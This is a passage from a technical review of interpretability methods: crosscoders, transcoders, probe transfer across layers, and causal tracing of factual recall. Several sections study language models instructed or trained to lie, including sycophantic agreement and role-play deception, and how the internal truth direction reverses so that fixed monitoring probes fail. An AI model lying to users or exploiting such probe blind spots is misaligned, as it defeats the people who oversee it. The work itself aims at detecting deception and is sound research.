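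A real model probably spreads some concepts over several layers and copies others from one layer to the next. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared features from SAEs trained on adjacent layers. Many features passed through from the layer below. Others resembled logical combinations of earlier features, and some became more specialised in later layers. The comparison is statistical, so, like a crosscoder, it can't easily show which layer caused what.

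### One set of directions for all layers

A multi-layer sparse autoencoder also learns a single set of features for the whole model. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) gave their autoencoder the activation from one layer at a time and treated each layer as a separate example. A feature therefore has the same direction at every layer, but its strength can differ between layers. A crosscoder feature instead has one strength shared across layers and a direction that can differ between them.

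On any single token, a feature was usually active at only one layer, although most features were active at many layers over 10 million tokens. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information.

They measured this using the variance of the layer number. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 4 for half of its tokens and only at layer 10 for the other half. Over all tokens, the average layer is 7 and the variance is 9, but within each token the variance is 0. In the models they tested, the variance within single tokens was only about 1–10% of a feature's total variance. But over all tokens, a typical feature was spread widely, with a variance 54–88% as large as the variance for all features together.

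These results seem to contradict the long-lasting features found with the crosscoder, but both could be right if a concept's direction drifts between layers. A crosscoder can follow a drifting concept as one feature, whereas a multi-layer autoencoder has to use different features as the direction changes. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this drift by applying the tuned lens to each layer's activations. Features then persisted across somewhat more layers on single tokens, but the overall results were similar. The lens applies one transformation per layer, so it may not undo every feature's drift.

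The autoencoder's design may also make a feature seem active at fewer layers than it is. The autoencoder kept only the 32 strongest features for each activation, so a feature could drop out simply because others had become stronger than it. Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the activations from all layers into one long vector, as a crosscoder in effect does. They abandoned this because a single list of strengths cannot show at which layers a feature is active, though they acknowledged that it might be better for detecting cross-layer superposition.

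### Most crosscoder features depend on about two layers

A long decoder vector at a layer shows that the feature helps to reconstruct that layer, but not that the crosscoder used the layer to detect the feature. In May 2026, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues measured the two separately in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B.

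To measure what a feature depends on, they replaced one layer's activation with zeros in the crosscoder's input and recorded by what proportion the feature's strength changed on average. Calling this dependence S(l) for layer l, they defined functional coherence as:

functional coherence = (S(1) + S(2) + … + S(8)) / largest S(l)

Functional coherence ranges from 1, if the feature depends on a single layer, to 8, if it depends equally on all eight. Suppose a feature's dependences on the layers are in the proportions 5, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. They add up to 8, and the largest is 5, so the functional coherence is 8/5 = 1.6. The value is close to 1 because the feature depends mostly on one layer, although three others have some effect. Norm coherence is the same ratio, calculated from the lengths of the decoder vectors instead of the dependences.

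For ordinary crosscoders, norm coherence averaged above 7, which suggests features spread almost evenly over the eight layers, but functional coherence averaged about 2. Judging a feature's spread by its decoder vectors, as earlier work had done, therefore greatly overstated how many layers the feature drew on.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure of crosscoders to learn features that span layers. We would also expect this result if the model mostly carries concepts from one layer to the next. A concept computed at one layer and preserved in the residual stream would help reconstruct every later layer, but the encoder would need to read it from only one. Low functional coherence shows that the crosscoder can encode a concept by reading only one or two layers, but not whether the other layers also contain it.

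### Training features to use more layers

Demou and colleagues made two changes to the crosscoder. First, they used factorisation, which constructs all the weights from a smaller set of shared components instead of giving each feature independent weights for every layer. What the crosscoder learns at one layer therefore also affects the others. Second, they used layer masking. During training, they set each layer's activation to zero with a probability of 5%, independently for each token, but still required the crosscoder to reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that draws on several layers can still work when one of them is masked, unlike a feature that relies on that layer alone.

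Factorisation alone did not raise functional coherence, but both changes together roughly doubled it. The most functionally coherent features responded to words related in meaning, such as US states and cities (6.9) or verbs of advocacy (7.1), whereas features for digits or closing brackets scored 1.0. A language model classed 3,319 features of the new crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B as meaningful concepts, compared with 405 for the ordinary one. This comparison tested only the version with both changes, so we can't tell from it which change was responsible for the increase.

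The other gains came mainly from factorisation. The researchers tested how well the best single feature could identify categories such as a text's language or a biography's profession, using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. These are the averages over six tasks for Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 64.8 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 51.2 |
| Factorised crosscoder | 81.9 |
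| Factorised crosscoder with masking | 73.0 |

Masking lowered the score on all four models, by roughly 5 to 9 points. Reconstruction error fell by 25–50% compared with the ordinary crosscoder, but masking did not contribute to this reduction. So the pressure to use more layers made features broader but lost some accuracy. High scores also need cautious interpretation in general. Shi and colleagues point to SAEs that came close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

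The higher coherence also does not prove that the language model itself spreads its concepts. In tests on Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose from about 2 without masking to about 4 with a masking probability of 10%, even though the language model stayed the same and only the crosscoder's training changed. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so a crosscoder trained with masking can learn to read a concept from several layers even if one layer made the concept and the rest only preserved it.

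Masking shows that the information is available at several layers, so a monitor that gets a poor reading from one layer may get a good one from another. But to show that the layers produced the concept together, researchers would have to alter the model's layers, not the crosscoder's input.

### When a tool skips the middle step

A cross-layer transcoder goes beyond describing activations and tries to reproduce the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used it to replace all the MLPs of a model with more readable parts. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

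predicted MLP output at layer l = W(1→l)·a(1) + W(2→l)·a(2) + … + W(l→l)·a(l)

Here a(k) lists the strengths of the features that take their input at layer k, and the matrix W(k→l) converts them into a contribution to layer l. If several MLPs process one concept in parallel, a single feature can represent all of them.

When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model in this way, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original predicted easily or got wrong. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms even when the outputs agree.

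Critics showed in 2026 how this can happen. Their example was a two-layer network, built by hand, with four inputs that are each +1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, which together detect whether each pair differs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), k = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

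output = ReLU(e + f + g + k − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the first-layer neurons equal 1 and the output is 1. If only one pair differs, the output is 0. The network needs both layers because the second-layer neuron depends entirely on the four first-layer neurons.

The critics trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network. It reproduced every output perfectly, but when training pushed it hard enough to use few features, none were active at the second layer. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs, as in a lookup table, and supplied the final answer directly. The transcoder therefore left out the intermediate step, where the second layer combines the two XOR results.

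The training loss encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the penalty on a feature depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. Four decoder vectors of length 1 form a vector of length √4 = 2, so a feature that contributes to four layers is penalized only twice as much as one that contributes to a single layer. Four separate features, one at each layer, would together incur four times the single-layer penalty. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder adds up the lengths instead, which removes this particular advantage.

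The evidence from real models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 Small, the critics found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the lowest layer as at later ones. Transcoders restricted to one layer each did not show this imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, the single-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and the cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to them. Steering with these features changed the predicted word from "sell" to "selling". However, nobody knows the true circuit, so the critics could not rule out that the single-layer transcoders had added steps that the model does not perform.

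Public cross-layer transcoders write heavily to later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined two of them, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and reported that features unlike any single neuron generally had more than 80% of their decoder length in layers above the one they read. This could reflect joint computation, persistence or skipped steps. The figure is high partly because early features have so many layers above them. A feature that read layer 2 of 16 and contributed equally to every layer from there on would have more than 90% of its decoder length above layer 2.

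### Testing whether layers depend on each other

Researchers can also test the dependence between layers in the model itself, without learning any features. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, compare what a layer adds with and without an earlier layer's contribution. If g_i(h) is what layer i adds when it receives the activation h, the effect of layer i on a later layer j is:

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

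In the network with scattered AND gates, δ is zero for every pair of layers because no layer uses what another has added. δ is nonzero in the XOR network, and also when a layer amplifies an existing concept. A large δ therefore points to amplification or a computation in several steps, rather than layers working independently in parallel.

Kim and Lim run three layers together, subtract the results of running each pair, add back the results of running each layer alone, and subtract the original activation. The remainder is the part that appears only when all three layers are present. They extend this to six neighbouring layers and divide the size of the remainder by the size of what the last layer adds. In Pythia-6.9B, this ratio rose during training from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. The ratio can exceed 1 because the remainder combines outputs from several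 runs.

These joint effects also matter for the model's predictions. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, subtracting the joint part from the residual stream raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same size (perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts text). The size of the effect varied greatly. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector doubled it. In Amber-7B the corresponding factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

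This is stronger evidence of cooperation between layers than any crosscoder provides, because it comes from altering the model. But it concerns the layers' output as a whole and does not identify a concept. A model could need six layers in sequence to predict the next word and still compute "this is a request for a weapon" at one of them. The tests also covered only adjacent layers, and skipping layers, like other forms of ablation, can produce activations unlike those the model normally produces.

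### Repeated units or a distributed code

Even within one layer, removing units one at a time can be misleading. If removing any single unit has no effect, the layer may contain many copies of the same unit, or it may spread each concept over units that are all different. Oskin's *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (July 2026) used a low-rank reconstruction test to distinguish the two.

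Oskin trained a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, in which many MLP units compute an approximate logical AND of two learned conditions. Removing any one of these units barely affected the model's predictions, but removing all of them raised its prediction error by 0.65 nats, nearly doubling its perplexity.

The test removes all the AND units in a layer and adds back a simplified version of their combined contribution, built from only r directions. Oskin increased r until the predictions recovered. The r needed is small if the layer contains many copies of a few operations and large if the units do many different things.

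At the lowest layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect. The layer was computing a few operations, each repeated across about 180 units. Near the top, at layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), restoring the same share took about 256 directions, a third of the model's 768 activation dimensions.

A large r does not by itself prove that the code is distributed, since 256 units with unrelated functions would need as many directions. Oskin therefore also checked whether any single unit matched the layer's operations. At the lowest layer, one unit could reproduce an operation with a correlation above 0.9. In the upper layers, each operation used 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7.

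A researcher who looked for the important units by how strongly their activations varied would have picked the wrong ones. At every layer, one direction accounted for 74–90% of the variance in the units' activations, but restoring that direction at layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the effect.

Even at that depth, single units still captured simple properties of the text. One unit at layer 10 separated newlines from other tokens perfectly. A more abstract operation, which responded to clause and sentence boundaries, involved 21 units, none of which could replace the whole set. Demou and colleagues' digit and US-state features show a similar contrast, but they spread over layers, while Oskin's spread over units within one layer. Only the spread over layers seriously hinders a linear probe at one layer.

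Oskin's model had a purpose-built architecture, and the results come from a single training run. In principle, researchers could apply the same test to the combined output of several layers and check whether any one layer could reproduce that output. Doing this in an ordinary model, for a concept such as harm, would address cross-layer superposition more directly than measuring the length of a decoder vector.

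## Does a concept keep the same direction from layer to layer?

A concept's direction can change from one layer to the next, as it did for many crosscoder features. A probe trained at the lower layer may then fail at the higher one, even though a new probe trained there would easily detect the concept. The direction can also depend on what the model is doing. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Representations in Motion* that when a model lies, the direction that separates true from false statements ends up nearly opposite to the one in an honest run.

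### What a fixed probe reads when a direction turns

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a probe at an early layer scores true statements 2 points higher than false ones on average. If the concept's direction then turns by an angle θ and the gap between the classes stays the same length, the old probe measures a gap of 2 × cos θ, while a probe refitted to the new direction still measures 2. The AUROC figures are for scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

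| Turn | Gap on the old probe | AUROC of the old probe | Gap on a refitted probe | AUROC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.76 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 180° | −2 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.92 |

If the concept's direction has turned by 90°, the old probe does no better than chance. If it has turned by 180°, the probe ranks most pairs of statements in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would fix this, but someone would have to know that the direction had turned.

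Refitting a probe for another layer, where the concept's direction is different, requires only new activations from the same texts. If the direction changed because the model began to lie, refitting also requires labelled examples of lying.

### Drift that affects every concept

The direction for any concept turns somewhat from layer to layer. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, followed the directions of about 200 mathematical concepts, such as "ring" and "metric space", through four models. A concept's directions at adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88–0.90, and the similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. Directions computed from random collections of the same texts drifted just as much, so Gangloff attributes the drift to the residual stream rather than to the concepts.

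The relations between concepts hardly changed, which suggests that their directions rotated together. Gangloff fitted one linear map between two layers on three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the directions of the rest. Four layers up, the predictions had a cosine of 0.79–0.91 with the true directions, compared with 0.58–0.79 when the directions were assumed to stay the same. These figures may be somewhat too high because the activations at every layer came from the same texts, so the layers shared any sampling noise.

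In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured larger changes in direction for 17 concepts in 29 models. Henry divided each model's layers into zones around those where a concept was most distinct, and compared the concept's direction at the start and end of each zone. The average cosine was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have given about 0.97. However, Henry ignored the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal would have counted as no change.

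In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a direction built from risk-taking personas drifted less, keeping a cosine similarity of about 0.4–0.5 with itself across 14–16 layers. The paper recommends comparing two directions within each layer before averaging over layers, so that any rotation they share doesn't affect the comparison.

### Honest and lying runs

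Yang and colleagues made their comparison within layers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, true and false statements under an honest prompt and under prompts telling it to lie. In each condition, they computed a direction at every layer from the activations at one token position:

d(l) = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

"True" and "false" refer here to the facts, whatever the model answers. They then took the cosine between the honest and lying directions:

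c(l) = d_honest(l)·d_lying(l) / (‖d_honest(l)‖ · ‖d_lying(l)‖)

In the earliest layers, activations from the two conditions largely overlapped. True and false statements then separated into clusters, and the honest and lying directions were roughly parallel. From about layer 9, the cosine between these directions fell until they were perpendicular and, by the later layers, nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to follow the instruction.

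Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, had found a similar reversal in the larger LLaMA-2-70b-chat. Up to about layer 23, many of their probes trained on honest runs also worked well on lying runs, and vice versa. In later layers, the honest and lying probes pointed in opposite directions, and accuracy on the other kind of run fell as low as 10%. They too suggested that the model estimates the truth and then negates it.

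The depth also fits earlier work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's features under different prompts. Features under deceptive and truthful prompts diverged most between layers 10 and 16, while those under truthful and neutral prompts stayed close at every layer. Changing the prompt's wording is therefore not enough to produce the shift.

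### Measuring rotation across tasks

To summarise the change in one number, Yang and colleagues took the largest fall in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half:

rotation = largest value of c(i) − c(j), with i in the first half and j in the second

The rotation measure runs from 0 to 2. If the cosine fell from 0.9 at layer 8 to −0.6 at layer 25, the rotation would be 1.5. A rotation of 1 could mean that parallel directions became perpendicular, or that the cosine fell from 0.5 to −0.5, so the number alone does not show a reversal.

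The researchers wrote 156 versions of the lying prompt to check that the result did not depend on one phrasing. They also tried three other tasks:

- In the sycophancy task, the user added a wrong opinion, such as that Beijing is in Serbia, and the system prompt told the model to agree.
- In the spatial task, Alice and Bob sat facing each other with a plant on Alice's left. The model had to say which side the plant was on for Alice or for Bob, and the direction separated left from right.
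- The hallucination task compared questions that the model usually answered correctly with questions that it usually got wrong. It served as a control, because nothing instructed the model to change an answer it knew.

For each task, they shuffled the class labels 10,000 times to estimate how much rotation would occur by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced at least as much rotation as the real labels.

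| Task | Prompts analysed | Average rotation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The evidence that the direction rotates between layers is strong for lying and for spatial perspective, which involves no deception. It is weaker for sycophancy than the paper's main text suggests, because most shuffles produced at least as much rotation as the nearly opposite directions described there. Hallucination, the intended control, had the lowest rotation but still passed the test. The values may be high partly because the measure is the largest fall among 256 pairs of layers, which noise alone can increase. Yang and colleagues add that hallucinated answers formed curves in their plots, which a single direction describes poorly.

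The pattern was also noisier in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which often failed to lie when told to.

### A growing answer could look like a rotation

The directions could reverse in this way without the representation of truth turning at all. Let T be the difference in activations that comes from a statement being true, and A the difference that comes from the model preparing to answer "true". In an honest run, true statements go with the answer "true". In a lying run they go with the answer "false". The measured directions are therefore:

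d_honest = T + A

d_lying = T − A

If T and A are perpendicular, the cosine between the two is:

c = (‖T‖² − ‖A‖²) / (‖T‖² + ‖A‖²)

If T keeps a length of 1 at every layer while A grows from 0 to 1 to 3, the cosine goes from 1 to 0 to −0.8, the sequence Yang and colleagues observed. Later layers would then only have added an answer to the residual stream, without changing how it represents truth.

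An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that truth can remain readable after a probe appears to have reversed. In a simple game, a model sees a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials may learn either.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave every rival a false answer. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 when predicting the truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, as it did at every layer from 4 onwards. But this second probe had about twice as many training examples. It may also have found a leftover copy of the input, because the prompt stated the true answer.

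Failed lies, in which the model is told to lie but answers truthfully, could help distinguish a growing answer from a true rotation. The growing-answer account predicts that the directions should stay parallel in these cases, which would give a rotation of zero. Yang and colleagues report an average rotation of 1.030 for failed lies and 1.448 for successful ones. The lower value for failed lies fits the growing-answer account, but it is still far from zero. Since that value comes from only six prompts, and noise inflates the measure, it does not rule out either account.

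### A few heads affect both the answer and the rotation

Yang and colleagues next looked for the components behind the lying. One attention head at a time, they replaced the head's output in honest runs with its average output in lying runs. Most heads had little or no effect on the answer, and the most influential were mostly in layers 13 to 15. Patching a handful of these together recovered most of the effect on behaviour and also increased rotation. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on behaviour or rotation.

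According to the paper, this does not directly establish that rotation causes the lying. The heads could produce both the false answer and the rotation without the rotation causing the answer. For example, the rotation could be a by-product of adding the answer to the residual stream. The heads also cannot explain why the divergence starts at layer 9, because they are in later layers.

Campbell and colleagues had found a similarly small group in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, made up of 46 heads in layers 19 to 23, or 0.9% of the model's heads. Copying these heads' outputs from honest runs into lying runs raised the share of correct answers about scientific facts from 4.4% to 83.0%. With the same prompts, the patched model answered 40–72% of questions correctly on five other topics. A change that appears in many layers' activations can therefore depend heavily on a few components, even if they don't account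 for all of it.

### Following a single run through the layers

A rotation describes averages over many statements, but a monitor has to evaluate one run at a time. Yang and colleagues therefore traced individual runs along three directions at every layer. These directions separated true from false statements, honest from lying runs, and successful from failed lies.

The runs' activations were close together in the early layers and began to diverge at about layer 9. Failed lies resembled successful ones along the honest–lying direction but resembled honest runs along the success–failure direction. The activations apparently reflected both whether the model was told to lie and whether it did.

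A simple classifier given these positions at every layer could tell honest runs, successful lies and failed lies apart with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was 77% on system prompts outside its training data, so it was not relying only on familiar wording.

The researchers then tested lies the model had not been told to tell, by giving it a role with an incentive to deceive, such as a salesperson trying to close a sale. A classifier trained on instructed lies was 68% accurate in these role-plays, and one trained on the role-plays was 76% accurate on instructed lies. The signs of lying evidently overlap in the two settings, but a monitor trained in only one would miss many lies in the other. Yang and colleagues compare their results with chance, not with a classifier that reads a single layer, so we can't tell from them how much following the whole trajectory adds.

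### Moving a probe from early to late layers

Even when a model isn't lying, a probe may not work far from the layer where it was trained. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B to predict how strongly the model prefers one task over another. The probes from layers 2–17 were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 29–59. Probes trained at layer 26 or later predicted well at any other layer in that range, but transfer between the early and late layers was poor in both directions. Missing information in the early layers does not explain this, since a probe trained and tested at layer 2 reached a correlation of about 0.6.

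Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report a larger failure in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They trained probes on the first 20% of layers to predict whether a model would answer a simple logic question correctly, then applied them to the last 40%. The error rate rose from 0.75% to 86.1% in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 3.2% to 86.3% in a Gemma model, far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The rise was smaller in a Qwen model, from 33.7% to 58.5%. In a DeepSeek model, the probe was wrong 97.3% of the time even in the early layers, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

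Yuan and Vlachos caution that the direction may not have reversed. Late activations may lie in a different region from the ones in training (covariate shift). If they all fell on one side of the probe's boundary and most cases belonged on the other, the error rate could be high without any reversal. Late layers may also compress many different inputs towards a few points that correspond to answers. This would fit the logic task, where the models nearly always gave the same answer, so whether they were right depended almost entirely on which label was correct. The experiment is good evidence against using a probe trained on early layers on late ones without retraining, but weak evidence about how the models represent truth.

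### Reusing one direction at every layer

Adding up each layer's contribution to a concept's score requires that the same direction represent the concept at every layer. This may be a reasonable assumption over a few adjacent layers, or within a stable block like the upper part of Gemma-3-27B. But a low score at a distant layer may only mean that the concept's direction has changed. It is safer to fit a separate probe at each layer, or to test whether a map like Gangloff's can convert the direction from one layer to another.

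Refitting a probe at each layer does not solve the problem of lying if all the training examples are honest. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, such a probe would learn that layer's honest direction and could still give the reverse of the correct answer on a lie. Adding labelled lies to the training data is the more direct remedy. Reading a lower layer might also work, because in each of the reversed cases for which Jayabahu plots results by layer, the probe trained only on ally trials scored 1.000 at some earlier layer.

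The best layer for a probe under one change in conditions may be a poor choice under another. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth directions for statements with and without accompanying text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most alike near layer 15. A probe near that layer should work best when context is added, but the honest and lying directions in the same model have already begun to separate by then.

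Refitting the probe for each new prompt can also create a reversal that a fixed probe would not show. Jayabahu tested 14 prompt variants on Llama-3.1-8B at the final layer, using probes trained on ally trials. When each variant had its own probe, AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on one reference prompt scored at least 0.875 on every variant. For the variant with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Both were perfect on ally trials, so accuracy on honest examples could not show which probe would still work when the model lied.

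## Is the layer where a concept is easiest to read the layer where it matters?

A probe can read a concept well at a layer where altering it has no effect on the model's answer. To find which layers matter, researchers change activations or weights layer by layer and measure how the output changes. The result depends heavily on what they change, as an early dispute about factual recall showed.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

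Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts such as the city the Space Needle is in. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes the correct answer, "Seattle", less likely.
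3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one activation with its clean version. The layers above then run as usual.

The effect of that activation is:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one clean activation) − P(Seattle, with noise only)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs accounted for most of this, since restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations in the last layers at the prompt's final token also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

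Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up a subject's properties and add them to the residual stream. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store a given fact equally well. To test the idea, they rewrote facts at a single layer with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table in which a key vector k for the subject retrieves a value vector v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", then change the weights:

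Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* is the Space Needle's key, and Λ is the vector that makes Ŵk* equal v*. C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This success seemed to confirm the tracing, but it does so only if edits at other layers work less well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, answered correctly. They traced each fact in windows of five layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers. Their score for an edit was the share of the possible increase in probability that it achieved:

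rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Tracing located many facts outside layers 4–9, where editing methods usually intervene, yet edits within that range also changed those facts. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. However, the average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict.

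The two results are compatible because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose layers 14 to 18 together add 3 to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 5 to the score for "Paris" can outweigh them without changing any of them. ROME finds such an edit by adjusting v* until the whole model gives the new answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. So a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was before, but this doesn't refute the tracing, which measures where the information is during a run.

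*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the same result in more models, but there are exceptions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing scores and editing success were closely correlated across the layers of one model, LLaDA (0.98), but much less so in the other, Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a wider range of layers.

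Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. The layer that tracing identifies must therefore partly depend on how the prompt asks for the fact.

### How a model recalls a fact

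Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a fact gets from the subject to the answer. Working with GPT-2 and GPT-J, they blocked attention between chosen tokens, or set the outputs of attention or MLPs to zero, over several adjacent layers at a time. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they found three steps:

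- Early MLPs add many properties of the subject at its last token. By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words that the logit lens gave at this position were related to the subject. Cancelling the early MLP outputs reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.
- Attention brings the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
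- In higher layers, attention heads at the last token extract the property that fits the relation, in this case "Apple". Blocking attention to the subject at these layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

In 68.2% of prompts, the model's answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer. In those prompts, the same word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activation, so the heads select one property from the many available. A probe at the subject's last token might detect "owned by Apple" even in a sentence about headphones, where the model never uses that property.

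Later work supports parts of this account but shows that the layers vary. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the two sites that Meng and colleagues identified, early layers at the subject and later layers at the last token, in every language model it tested. In models extended to accept images, only the later site was active. *Moir* (2026) traced recall to layers 2–8 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 8–14 in OLMo2-7B. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The layers can also depend on the type of knowledge. In GPT-J, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and descriptions of a rule to layers 2–4 but particular instances to layers 13–15.

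The importance of MLPs varies between models more than it first appeared to. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. Early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models, but early attention had larger ones in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Restoring that attention brought the answer back, but corrupting it again in an otherwise restored run had little effect. Choe and colleagues think the corruption method was too weak, and they did find an effect when they set the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero. The discrepancy could also arise because other components can do the same job.

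*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found such redundancy in the layers that process the subject. As its title indicates, these layers need not be next to each other. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises other work in which several mechanisms each add to the score of the right answer. The three steps are still a good outline, but each may involve many layers, and a model may be able to do without some of those layers.

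### A readable layer where steering does nothing

Steering offers a more direct comparison with probes, because researchers can test both at the same layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". At each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, Billa subtracted the average activation on all other prompts from the average on prompts with one target answer. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations on the other prompts should make the target answer more likely.

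A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. In a demonstration with London landmarks, steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same method had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the stack.

The model still uses the early activations, since it could not answer without information about the words in the prompt. A probe at the lowest layer probably succeeds by detecting those words. The failure involved one particular vector, an average over many prompts, and later layers may not respond to it as they would to a real change of wording.

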